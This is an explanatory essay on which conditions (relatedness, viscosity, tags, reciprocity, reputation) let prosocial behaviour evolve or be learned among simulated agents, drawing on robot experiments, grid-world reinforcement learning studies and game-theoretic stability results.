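# What must be present for prosocial behaviour to evolve among simulated agents

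## The question and how simulations test it

Biologists who study the evolution of cooperation try to explain why individuals help one another when natural selection favours whoever leaves the most offspring. Darwin considered the problem, and later biologists have studied it in ants, lions and people. Researchers also study it in simulations, where they place a population of artificial agents in a shared world, let it evolve or learn, and observe whether the agents share and rescue or only take what they can. When each agent is selected or rewarded only for its own score, the agents usually exploit one another. Prosocial behaviour, meaning any behaviour that benefits another agent, whatever produces it, does appear under some conditions, but it is much less clear which of those conditions are necessary.

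*Recreating the caring drive*, a forum post by a user called Catnee on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend), proposes training a simulated "mother" agent to look after a weaker "baby" agent and then studying the mechanism that results. When a commenter asked why the post focused on parenting rather than helping a good friend, Catnee replied partly that prosocial behaviour among peers should have many more requirements than maternal care. Catnee named the ability to communicate and some benefit from living in a group, which usually comes from specialisation (different members persistently doing different tasks), but added "i haven't thought about it too much though".

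In the same comment, Catnee remarks that even a completely selfish agent should try to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other) if the players meet repeatedly and don't know when the meetings will stop. This is a difficulty for the conjecture, because that game has no messages or division of labour. Either the conjecture is false for ordinary cooperation, or it concerns something more demanding. The commenter thought that anyone who wanted simulated peers to cooperate could follow the known recipe for eusociality, the colony life of ants and similar insects in which some castes never reproduce. That points to family ties, which Catnee's list leaves out.

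Three narrower terms remove some of the confusion. Cooperation is an act that benefits others and may also benefit the actor, immediately or later. Altruism benefits another but leaves the actor worse off overall. Care is sustained help that tracks the needs of a partner who cannot repay it. Whether an act counts as altruism depends on whether we measure the actor's fitness, which decides which agents are copied into the next generation, or its reward, the signal from which an agent learns during its life. The same act can lower one and raise the other. Suppose an experimenter rewards a mother agent for every moment that her baby stays alive. If she starves herself to feed it, she loses fitness but gains reward, so her act is altruistic only when measured by fitness.

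None of these words refers to a motive. Catnee preferred to study maternal care because it looks less selfish than cooperation between peers, but the commenter did not accept the contrast. Parents can have selfish reasons to want successful children, since a child's status may reflect on them and, in some cultures, grown children support their elders. Watching a parent feed a child therefore reveals no more about motive than watching two friends trade favours. The commenter suggested an extra test, such as changing the balance of power in the simulation and checking whether former cooperators start betraying each other. With simple simulated agents, an experimenter can read the reward function and see what an agent does once helping no longer benefits it, and it isn't obvious that a small neural network has any motive beyond what these show.

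### What "requirement" can mean

Communication is strictly necessary for prosocial behaviour if such behaviour never arises without it. One clean simulation in which agents cooperate without communicating would refute that claim, but no number of failed runs can prove it, because a different setup might still produce cooperation. Communication is sufficient if adding it to a population of exploiters leads to cooperation. An ingredient can easily be necessary in some setting without being sufficient there.

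Weaker readings are often more plausible. An ingredient may be replaceable, so that agents fail without it only if they have no substitute. If messages matter because they reveal who is likely to cooperate, a visible record of past conduct might work as well, and agents would then need the information but not the messages themselves. An ingredient may also be merely helpful, making cooperation appear sooner or in more runs. Or it may be a result of cooperation that observers mistake for its cause. Agents with opposed interests have little reason to send honest signals or to heed them, so useful communication could develop among agents who already cooperate. The final population would then show both signalling and helping, just as it would if signalling had come first.

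Simulation can distinguish between these readings because an experimenter can rerun history. The basic test is to run the population with and without the ingredient from many random starting points, hold everything else fixed, and compare the results. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, recommends similar control for robots whose controllers or bodies evolve over generations, by fixing all but one of the subsystems and letting only the parameters in the genome vary. He also describes an example from outside the study of cooperation, in which Clune and colleagues evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced networks without separate modules. When the researchers added a second selection pressure, against connections, modular networks evolved and adapted faster to new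 environments. The added pressure was the only difference between the two conditions, so the change in results could be attributed to it.

Removing one ingredient of social behaviour often changes another. Suppose a researcher tries to rule out specialisation by giving every member of a team the same controller. The team members are now clones, which raises relatedness r, or how much more likely than chance the recipient of help is to carry the actor's helping trait. If the clones cooperate, the researcher has learned only that agents can manage without specialisation when relatedness is very high. The timing of the removal also matters. If an experimenter mutes agents that have coordinated by signals for a thousand generations, cooperation will probably collapse, since their behaviour has come to depend on the signals. The collapse would reveal little about whether a population that had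 been silent from the start could have found another way to cooperate. To learn what cooperation needs in order to arise, the experimenter has to remove the ingredient at the beginning.

Some ingredients are hard to remove because the designer built them in. Winfield points out that experimenters design the first generation by hand, including its sensors, means of movement and control system, and that runs are short by biological standards. One study he discusses evolved swimming robots for ten generations of three individuals each. It could model how a backbone improves, but not how one first evolves. Similarly, agents whose list of actions already includes "clean the river" don't have to invent cleaning, only to do it when it benefits others. Winfield adds that such experiments model artificial selection, which is closer to farm breeding than to evolution in the wild, because the experimenter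 decides what counts as success. They are good for showing that a condition can produce cooperation under a stated scoring rule, but are much weaker evidence that the same condition did so in nature.

### Three small games

Whether an ingredient is needed depends heavily on what the agents can gain, and most of the theory specifies those gains using a few very small games. The table gives one agent's payoff in each situation. A defector is an agent that does not cooperate.

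| Game | Everyone cooperates | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Public goods game (n = 4, M = 2, contribution of 1) | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the donation game, each of two agents chooses whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by a cost c and raises the partner's by a benefit b. If c is 1 and b is 3, an agent gets 1 more by withholding help, whatever its partner does, but two agents who help get 2 each, while two who don't get nothing. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and gives the prisoner's dilemma printed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

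The public goods game extends the problem to a group of n agents. Each may put 1 unit into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor M and shared equally among all n agents. A contributor therefore gets back M/n of each unit it contributes. With M = 2 and n = 4, for example, it gets back 0.5. The dilemma exists when M lies between 1 and n, because each contribution then benefits the group but leaves the contributor worse off. An agent that takes its share without contributing is free-riding. If M is greater than n, a contributor gets back more than it contributed, so self-interest is enough to explain contributing.

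The stag hunt differs in that a hunter does worse by cheating a cooperator. Two hunters who take a stag together get 4 each, while a hunter who goes after smaller game gets 3 if the other is waiting for the stag and 1 if not. The risk is that one hunter waits for the stag and the other doesn't come, which leaves the first with nothing. If the partner cooperates with probability p, waiting for the stag earns 4p on average and hunting smaller game earns 3p + (1 − p), so waiting is better whenever p is above one half. Agents who trust each other that much will keep cooperating without further help.

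Leibo and colleagues use a definition of a social dilemma that covers all these two-player cases. Mutual cooperation must be better for a player than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting and being exploited. Players must also be tempted to defect by greed (exploiting a cooperator is better than cooperating with it), fear (mutual defection is better than being exploited), or both. The donation game has both, while the stag hunt has only fear. This difference matters for the conjecture about communication, because a believable promise to cooperate could be all that two stag hunters need. In a single round of the donation game, the promise changes nothing, since a defector has every reason to make it too.

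### Three ways for agents to change

Selection copies agents into the next generation according to their fitness, with small random changes. An agent doesn't have to benefit from what it does, or perceive anything at all. A helping trait spreads if its carriers leave more copies on average than the rest of the population.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns within its own lifetime by trying actions, receiving rewards and coming to favour the actions that have earned more reward. When several agents do this in a shared environment, each learning from its own reward, it is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). In Leibo and colleagues' method, each agent estimates how much reward will follow each action. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest estimate among the next step's actions. The discount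 factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. They set it to 0.99, so a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Each agent treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about how they learn.

Agents can also copy strategies from each other. An agent compares its payoff with that of another agent it can observe and tends to adopt the other's behaviour if the other is doing better. Winfield mentions real robots that developed behavioural traditions this way, with mutation and selection acting on behaviours instead of genes. The mathematics can look a lot like that of genetic selection, but a copied habit can spread quickly between families and groups, and its spread depends on which agents can observe which others.

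A result obtained with one of these processes may fail under another. In the donation game, if every agent always meets an exact copy of itself, once, with no memory of earlier rounds, helpers take over under selection because pairs of helpers earn 2 each and pairs of defectors earn 0. If the two copies instead learn by reinforcement, each finds that withholding help saves 1 whatever its partner does. Both end up with 0, because each learns only from its own reward, which doesn't include the success of its copies. If agents instead imitate others, a defector that imitates a prosperous helper gains only if its own next partner also helps. Otherwise it loses 1, and others are less likely to imitate it.

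Experimenters can also give agents a concern for others that might not evolve on its own. If they write that concern directly into the reward, a learner may help complete strangers. But Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) note in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* that evolutionary theory predicts no altruism when each agent carries its own evolving reward weights and meets the others at random.

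### From payoff tables to grid worlds

In the small games, cooperating is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real social dilemmas unfold over time, that cooperativeness comes in degrees, and that it is a property of a policy (an agent's whole way of choosing actions) more than of any one act. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, which are games of many steps with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies whose long-run payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma.

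The first game, Gathering, puts two agents on a grid where apples are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents had learned to fire often where apples were scarce or removals were long, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removals were brief. In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both are rewarded if they are both near when one of them catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the reward for joint captures was larger or when the distance that counted as near was greater.

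The researchers calculated the payoffs for cooperative and defecting policies and found that both games were prisoner's dilemmas. Yet they also report a factor that encourages cooperation in one game and discourages it in the other. This makes it hard to generalize about what cooperation requires, because two games with the same payoff structure can differ in what agents must learn in order to cooperate.

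Two later games, Cleanup and Harvest, became standard, and Wang and colleagues give their rules. In both, five agents play for 1,000 steps, each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares, and every apple is worth 1 to whoever collects it. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a separate body of water. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and past a critical level none grow. Each episode starts past that level, so someone has to leave the field and clean before anyone can eat, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, nobody has to clean. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Agents in both games can also tag one another, which takes 1 from the tagger's reward and 50 from the target's, so they can punish free-riders.

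Cleanup resembles a public goods game in which cleaning is the contribution. Agents could easily specialise, with one cleaning while others pick. Harvest requires restraint from every agent, and it's harder to see what a division of labour would add. A factor that matters in one game may well make no difference in the other.

Agents trained on their own reward did badly at both. In the baseline runs of Wang and colleagues, the group's total reward settled at 0 in Cleanup and at 400 in Harvest, which is what the group collects when everyone picks as fast as possible. The ability to punish was there throughout and did not rescue them. Nor did selection: the training procedure also copied the policies of individually successful agents, so the baseline failed under learning and individual selection combined. (The same researchers did reach high scores by evolving what the agents found rewarding,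 under particular arrangements of who played with whom or who shared a reward function.)

These results date from 2017 and 2018 and come from small networks that knew nothing beyond the game. The agents in Gathering had two hidden layers of 32 units each. The results don't establish a law about self-interested learners, and even at the time the evidence was mixed, since the Gathering agents were much less aggressive when apples were plentiful. That is only weak evidence for cooperation without special requirements, though, because agents surrounded by apples have little to gain from fighting. Cleanup is the more useful baseline for testing a proposed requirement, because plain learners score nothing there and can't do better unless some agents do unrewarded work that benefits the others.

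## Relatedness: help that reaches copies of the helper

Suppose a few agents in a population of defectors carry a gene for helping whoever they meet in the donation game. If partners meet at random, defectors receive as much help as helpers do, so their average payoff is higher by c, the cost of helping. Increasing the benefit b doesn't change this difference, because it raises everyone's average payoff equally. Unconditional help can spread under selection only if its benefits go to other carriers of the gene more often than they would by chance. Any process with this effect is a form of assortment. The most familiar form is interaction between relatives, who tend to inherit the same genes.

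### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 how much assortment is enough for helping to spread. In the donation game, a helper's average payoff is b times the chance that its partner also helps, minus c. A defector's average payoff is b times the chance that its own partner helps. Helpers do better when the difference between those two chances, multiplied by b, is greater than c. That difference is the relatedness r, so helping spreads if rb > c, which is known as Hamilton's rule.

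In this example, c = 1, b = 3, and one agent in ten is a helper. Each agent meets a copy of itself with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a helper's partner helps | 32.5% | 55% |
| Chance that a defector's partner helps | 7.5% | 5% |
| Helper's average payoff | −0.025 | 0.65 |
| Defector's average payoff | 0.225 | 0.15 |

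At r = 0.25, helpers' payoff is 0.25 lower than non-helpers' and they die out, while at r = 0.5 it is 0.5 higher and they spread. The two payoffs are equal when r = c/b, which is one third here. A different starting share of helpers would change every payoff in the table but neither of these differences.

The r in the rule measures similarity relative to the rest of the population. Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen (2004), in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags*, calculate it across every act of help. They take the frequency of the helping gene among the recipients, subtract its frequency in the population, and divide by the same difference for the helpers. In the right-hand column above, 55% of the recipients carry the gene, against 10% of the population and 100% of the helpers, so r is 45/90, or 0.5. Two agents can share nearly all their genes and still have an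 r of zero if everyone else has those genes too. Agents from different families can have a high r if something other than kinship brings carriers together, such as matching cooperators with each other, which Wang and colleagues tried in Cleanup. r is negative when help goes to agents that are less likely than average to carry the gene.

### Robots that could share food

Field biologists can rarely measure b and c, so most tests of the rule in animals are only qualitative. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this problem in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by evolving simulated robots, for which they could set relatedness, b and c. Eight small wheeled robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A neural network with six sensory inputs and three hidden neurons controlled each robot. Two of its three outputs set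 the wheel speeds, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the reward for each item it delivered. If the robot kept the reward, it gained c. If it shared, it gained nothing, and the other seven robots split b equally. The network's connection strengths came from 33 genes, which started at random values.

The researchers set relatedness (r) by cloning. A group of eight clones had an r of 1, and a group of seven clones and one outsider had an r of about 0.75. Mixtures of three genomes gave values near 0.5 and 0.25, and random grouping gave 0. They crossed these five levels with five ratios of c to b and evolved 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome depended on its own fitness relative to that of all 1,600 robots in the population.

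First-generation robots, which had random networks, shared about half of the items they delivered. Sharing then rose to a high level in every treatment where r was greater than c/b and fell to a low one wherever r was smaller. It never quite reached 100% or zero, because mutation kept producing a few robots that behaved differently. Where r equalled c/b, the average stayed near one half but individual populations drifted far apart, as expected if selection favours neither behaviour. When c/b was only 0.01, sharing became very common at every positive level of relatedness but stayed close to zero among unrelated robots, where there was no assortment.

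These robots could not send signals or remember earlier encounters. They all had the same body, started from random positions and had no assigned roles. In the groups with an r of 1, they also had identical networks, so no robot had an inborn specialisation. This refutes the strict claim that prosocial behaviour needs communication or specialisation. It is weaker evidence against what Catnee meant, which was helping among peers, because a group of clones is more like an ant colony than a group of friends. Waibel and colleagues also make the comparison with social insects.

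Textbook derivations of Hamilton's rule assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. Hamilton's inequality still marked the point where altruism began to evolve, even though the robots' genes often violated both assumptions. In two treatments that the researchers examined more closely, a single moderate mutation changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25% in over 40% of cases, and the effect of one mutation depended on the state of another gene in nearly 60% of cases.

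Two features of the design made it easier for prosocial behaviour to evolve, though. Every network had an output for sharing from the start, so the ability to share didn't have to evolve. The payoffs were also additive, meaning that a shared item was worth the same to the other robots whether or not they shared anything themselves.

### When help is worth more in company

The effects of real help often aren't additive. In the earlier donation game, with c = 1, b = 3 and r = 0.25, two helpers who meet might each gain a bonus of 0.8. When helpers are very rare, a helper meets another about a quarter of the time, so the bonus is worth 0.2 on average, which is less than the deficit of 0.25. Once more than about 8% of the population helps, helpers meet often enough for the average bonus to exceed the deficit. The original b, c and r alone therefore no longer determine whether helping spreads,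 because it also depends on how common helpers already are.

Whether a case like this violates Hamilton's rule depends partly on how costs and benefits are defined. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, distinguishes two ways to calculate them. The first is to work out what would change if an agent acted differently, which makes violations possible. The second is to fit a regression (a best-fitting straight line) to the fitness of the agents in the population, and then the rule always holds. With the second method, however, b and c may change whenever the mix of helpers and defectors does, so an experimenter can learn less from them in advance.

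Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds further terms to the regression. If helping has both a linear and a quadratic effect, each effect has its own benefit and relatedness, and the sum of the two products must exceed c. The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) presents this work as resolving one of the biggest theoretical disputes in evolutionary biology. However, the journal's assessment, printed with the paper, calls the analysis valuable and convincing but "not entirely new", and the accompanying commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, traces the idea of nonlinear regression back to 1985.

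In simulations such as Cleanup, the agents' efforts combine, because a little cleaning has no benefit until the waste falls below the critical level. A researcher therefore can't predict whether five agents will clean just by putting their relatedness into the two-player inequality.

### Learners with relatedness in their reward

Relatedness has no effect on agents that learn only from their own rewards, even if they are exact copies. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, change the reward by giving each agent a genotype, a string of genes used only to determine how much the agent's reward depends on others. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match, so 1111 and 1110 have an h of 0.75. After each game, an agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's.

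In the donation game, helping changes this combined reward by hb − c. If h is greater than c/b, helping is the better move whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears.

Their first experiment had 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each. At each step, every agent played against all the others and against itself. Agents could recognise individual opponents and learned a separate response to each, but they couldn't see an opponent's genes or remember what it had done. The discount factor was 0, so they considered only the current game. Whether they began as cooperators, defectors or a mixture, they learned to cooperate with opponents whose h exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. Without the added term in the reward, all the agents defected.

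In the second experiment, agents could not recognise their opponents, so each had to treat everyone alike. There were eight communities of eight agents, with one genotype per community. Agents had nine links on average, and the researchers varied how many of these led outside the community. Cooperation was more common when most links stayed inside the community and when b was large relative to c. The added reward does not explain all of the cooperation, because some agents cooperated without it. This is surprising, since an agent that considers only the current game always earns more by defecting. Imperfect learning might explain it.

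It is not clear that we can learn much about how helping evolves from either result, since the experiments involved no reproduction or mutation. Rosseau and colleagues point out that their findings match Hamilton's rule, but this was almost inevitable because the researchers wrote the inequality into the reward and the agents learned to collect it. The first experiment does show that an agent can learn to favour its relatives without any direct knowledge of who they are, as long as something rewards it for their success.

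The similarity h also differs from the r in Hamilton's rule because it includes whatever two agents have in common by chance. When a population contains every possible string of two-variant genes, two agents picked at random match at about half of the positions, so their h is about 0.5, although their r is about 0. With b = 3 and c = 1, a learner in the first experiment would help an average stranger, but selection would eliminate a gene for such help.

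So this kind of reward can replace relatedness during learning. If a designer supplies the reward, agents will help whomever the designer chooses, related or not, but if it has to evolve, assortment is needed again, as Wang and colleagues noted. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a larger world in which agents gather food, fight, reproduce and mutate. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, an earlier version of the work, had already described a planned move to an open-ended world. Even there, agents would start with concern for relatives built in.

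### Neighbours and visible tags

Assortment can still arise if nobody arranges the groups or writes the reward, because offspring stay close to their parents. Biologists call such a population viscous. An agent that helps its neighbours will then often help relatives, without needing to recognise them. But relatives also compete for the same space. If an agent helps its sister have more offspring, those offspring may fill the sites where its own would have settled. The robots avoided this problem because they shared food within a group but competed with the whole population to reproduce.

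Agents could also direct their help using a tag, a visible and heritable mark that has no inherent meaning. In an early model, described in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001), agents helped others with similar tags and cooperation persisted. The biologists Roberts and Sherratt objected that the agents had no choice about helping those with identical tags. Given a choice, some would carry the tag and accept help but give none, and the tag would stop being a reliable guide. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod conceded in their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?* (2002), that the agents had no such choice.

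Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, gave agents that choice and tested tags and viscosity separately and together. Every agent had one of four colours. One gene determined whether it helped agents of its own colour, and another whether it helped other colours. Colour and behaviour mutated independently, so cheats with the right colour could appear at any time. In the viscous versions, agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid, interacted with their four neighbours, and could reproduce only into an empty adjacent site. The table gives the results after 2,000 periods, averaged over ten runs. "Altruists" includes agents that help only their own colour.

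| Version | Altruists, c/b = 1/3 | Choices to help, c/b = 1/3 | Altruists, c/b = 2/3 | Choices to help, c/b = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no tags | 4.6% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Tags only | 22.0% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Viscosity only | 74.4% | 75.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Viscosity and tags | 89.0% | 74.2% | 68.0% | 56.1% |

Tags alone did little to sustain helping, much as Roberts and Sherratt would have expected. Viscosity alone sustained it when helpers gave up little but not when they gave up a lot, and viscosity and tags together sustained it in both cases. Altruists made up at least half of the population up to a c/b (the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain) of 0.47 with viscosity alone and 0.78 with tags as well. They also took over a grid that began full of egoists, agents that never help.

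The combination works because helpers are more likely than egoists to fill empty sites at the borders between clusters. An agent's basic chance of reproducing in each period is 12%. Giving help lowers it by 1 percentage point and receiving help raises it by 3. A helper at the edge of its cluster that exchanges help with two neighbours of its own colour therefore has a 16% chance. An egoist of another colour with two egoist neighbours stays at 12%, so the helper is more likely to fill an empty site between them. An egoist born inside a cluster of helpers of its own colour does better than either at first, since it receives help and gives none. But its offspring settle beside it, and as they multiply, their neighbours are mostly other egoists, who give them no help.

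Axelrod and colleagues measured relatedness (r) in a similar simulation with the same cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of one third. Between neighbours of the same colour, r started at 0, rose to 0.63 within 25 generations as clusters formed, and had fallen to 0.33, almost exactly c/b, after 2,000. They attribute the fall to the growth of the clusters, because offspring in a large cluster have to settle further from their parents. Neighbours of the same colour are then less closely related, which stops helping from taking over completely. Between neighbours of different colours, r was about zero, which explains why most agents evolved to refuse them help. When the researchers placed offspring at random, or had agents interact at random, fewer than 1% of interactions were cooperative.

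### Do tags add any cooperation?

Researchers disagree about how much the tags contribute. In Hammond and Axelrod's results at the lower cost, adding tags raises the proportion of altruists but leaves the proportion of choices to help at about 75%. Most of the altruists now help only their own colour, so the additional altruists make up for the help no longer given to other colours. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (Bausch, 2015) reports that more cooperation evolves in Hammond and Axelrod's model without groups than with them. If so, cooperation can survive favouritism towards one's own group but doesn't depend on it.

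Yet in the simulation by Axelrod and colleagues, 91% of interactions were cooperative with four tags and only 15.6% when all tags looked alike. The ratio of cost to benefit was the same in both models, so the difference probably came from where offspring were placed. Hammond and Axelrod placed them only next to a parent, so being a neighbour was already good evidence of kinship. In the other model, offspring settled as close to the parent as they could, which could be some distance away in a crowded world, and a tag then added information that location didn't provide. Cooperation needed local reproduction and local interaction in both models. Whether it also needed tags depended on how well location alone indicated kinship, and on the cost of helping.

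The role of relatedness also bears on whether these models explain ethnocentrism, the tendency to favour one's own group over others, as researchers have often assumed. Same-coloured neighbours on the grid usually share recent ancestors, so an agent that favours its own colour is mostly favouring its family. People also favour strangers who carry the same badge. The closest case here is the version with tags and random meetings, where agents chose to help only 14.5% of the time. Tags can be more effective in some other populations without neighbourhoods. *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2009) analyses one where any two individuals are equally likely to meet and behaviour can depend on how similar they look. However, such models tend to rely on a very large number of possible tags and on tags mutating at a different rate from behaviour.

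De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015), in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, tested what happens as the neighbourhoods break up. They added memory to the grid model, so that an agent could base its behaviour either on a partner's group or on how that partner had treated it last time, and they gave each agent a fixed chance per step of moving to a random empty site. When nobody moved, about 75% of agents based their behaviour on group, and most of those helped their own group and refused to help others. When the chance of moving was above 2%, about 80% relied on the partner's past behaviour instead, and some 70% of these played tit-for-tat, copying what the partner did in their last encounter. Clusters had thinned out, so a shared tag was a poor guide to how a partner would behave, but the partner's own record was still useful. But when the chance of moving rose above 10%, most agents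 defected.

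## Reciprocity, reputation and sanctions among unrelated agents

The tit-for-tat players in De and colleagues' grid world practised reciprocity, in which an agent can benefit from helping a stranger because doing so changes how others treat it afterwards. The recipient returns the help in direct reciprocity, while in indirect reciprocity a third agent does so because it has seen or heard what the helper did. Such help counts as cooperation but not as altruism, since the helper gains a net benefit.

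Suppose that in the donation game (c = 1, b = 3) an agent's partner helps for as long as it gets help, and stops for good after one refusal. If the agent refuses now, it gets 3 and then nothing. If it keeps helping, it gets 2 in every round, for a discounted total of 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is more than 3 if γ is above one third. For any b and c, the condition is γ > c/b. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed direct reciprocity in 1971, and the usual condition for it to evolve under selection is the same, except that the probability of another meeting replaces γ. Hamilton's rule also has this form, because it requires r to exceed c/b. In all three cases, enough of the benefit must return to the helper or reach copies of its helping gene.

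Reciprocity requires several conditions that help between clones doesn't. The agents must meet again, or others must be able to see a record of what they did. There must be some memory of past behaviour that agents can match to the right partner. Agents must also give enough weight to the future and not know which round will be the last. If they knew, nobody would gain by helping in that round, so the threat to stop helping would not deter anyone in the round before it, and so on back to the start. That is why Catnee specified that the players don't know when the meetings will stop.

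Slow responses weaken the incentive further. If a refusal loses an agent one act of help that would have arrived k steps later, γ^k must exceed c/b for helping to be the better choice. With γ at 0.99, as in Leibo and colleagues' grid worlds, and c/b at one third, the response has to come within 109 steps, whereas in a game defined by a payoff table it comes on the next move.

### Which policies learners can sustain

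Most of the theory of reciprocity assumes selection or imitation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out which cooperative policies hold up when each agent learns only from its own reward. Their main learner estimates the value of each action, much as Leibo and colleagues' agents do. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

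To test a policy, the researchers suppose that every agent already follows it and calculate what an agent would earn in the long run from each action, in every situation it can observe. The policy is stable if the prescribed action is strictly the best in every situation. Small errors in the estimates then die away, and the agents return to the policy. The researchers proved this for their main learner and found the same criterion for a second common type of learner, which adjusts its policy directly.

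In their repeated donation game, each agent sees only what the two players did in the previous round. The table gives the conditions for five policies. The last column shows the results of the researchers' exact formulas for agents that explore 10% of the time.

| Policy | When the agent helps | Stable with very little exploration | With b = 3, c = 1 | The same, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
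| Always defect | Never | Always | Always | Always |
| Grim trigger | Only after both helped | γ > c/b | γ > 0.33 | 0.39 < γ < 0.97 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | After both helped or both refused | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.65 |
| Tit-for-tat | After the partner helped | Never | Never | Never |
| Always cooperate | Always | Never | Never | Never |

Grim trigger is the unforgiving policy from the example above. An agent playing win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if its partner helped and switches if its partner refused. When one of two such agents refuses, both refuse in the next round and then both help again. The refuser gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2. It gains 1 now and loses 2 a round later, so γ must be above one half to deter refusal. A milder punishment requires more patient agents, and if b is no more than twice c, no γ below 1 is high enough.

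Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for reciprocity, fails here. If γ is 0.9 and an agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, refusing saves the agent 1 but loses the partner's help in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. This holds whatever the partner has just done, so the agent does better to help even right after a refusal, even though tit-for-tat requires refusing then. It therefore learns to help unconditionally, and its partner then does better by always refusing. Two tit-for-tat players that have never refused are in equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because neither gains by changing strategy. Geng and colleagues' criterion is stricter because it also covers what agents do after a mistake, which matters because agents that explore make mistakes often.

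Exploration also causes problems for grim trigger, though less obviously. After a refusal, two grim-trigger agents keep refusing until both happen to help in the same round. Because exploration makes the partner sometimes help at random, an agent that offers help has a small chance of restarting cooperation. If the agent values future rewards enough, that chance outweighs what it loses by helping, so it offers help when grim trigger prescribes refusing. Grim trigger therefore lasts only if γ is below an upper limit. Win-stay, lose-shift has no such limit because it already gives agents a way to return to cooperation.

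### Reputation

Geng and colleagues model indirect reciprocity in a population where each agent has a good or a bad reputation. An agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, helping earns an agent a good reputation and refusing earns it a bad one. They test the discriminator policy, which is to help good partners and refuse bad ones.

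An agent that refuses to help a good partner saves c. Its next partner notices the refusal with probability q and withholds help worth b, so helping is better if γq > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent whose reputation is always visible needs a γ above one third. If partners see its reputation only half the time, γ must be above two thirds, and if they see it a third of the time or less, no γ is high enough. An agent with a bad record gains by hiding it, which lowers q.

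This result depends on the researchers' decision to make agents refuse bad partners and learn only how to treat good ones. Under image scoring, refusing a bad partner damages an agent's reputation just as much as refusing a good one. So if helping good partners is worthwhile, helping bad ones is too, and agents with a free choice would stop discriminating, which is also the problem with tit-for-tat.

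Richer rules avoid this problem because they also depend on whom the agent refused. Theorists have identified eight combinations of rule and policy, known as the leading eight, under which helping a good partner earns a good reputation, refusing a good partner earns a bad one, and a good agent can refuse a bad partner and keep its good reputation. Geng and colleagues found that all eight are stable if reputations are almost always visible and γ > c/b. In simulations, agents that began as defectors could reach each of the eight.

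However, these models assume that every agent applies the same rule and that the record updates correctly after every encounter. Agents never have to report what happened, so the models don't address whether gossip would be honest. The models show that agents can learn to act well under a reputation system they are given, but not that agents can evolve one.

A shared environment can replace memory and recognition of individuals, at least when each agent's conduct affects it enough. In another version, two agents play a donation game in which help brings a larger benefit while their environment is productive and a smaller one while it is degraded. Any refusal degrades the environment, and it recovers once both agents help. If the two benefits are 3 and 1, helping in both states is stable when γ is above one half. The agents don't need to remember each other, because the state of the environment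 shows whether anyone has recently refused. Unconditional help is stable here, unlike in the ordinary repeated game, because it keeps the environment productive, which benefits the helper too. The effect weakens as the group grows, and the researchers derive a maximum group size for it.

### Whether learners get there

A policy is stable if agents keep it once they have it. Always refusing is also stable, at every γ and every level of exploration in the table. Catnee's remark that a selfish agent should cooperate if the meetings may continue is therefore a little too strong. Such an agent has a reason to help a partner that reciprocates, but no reason to help one that always refuses.

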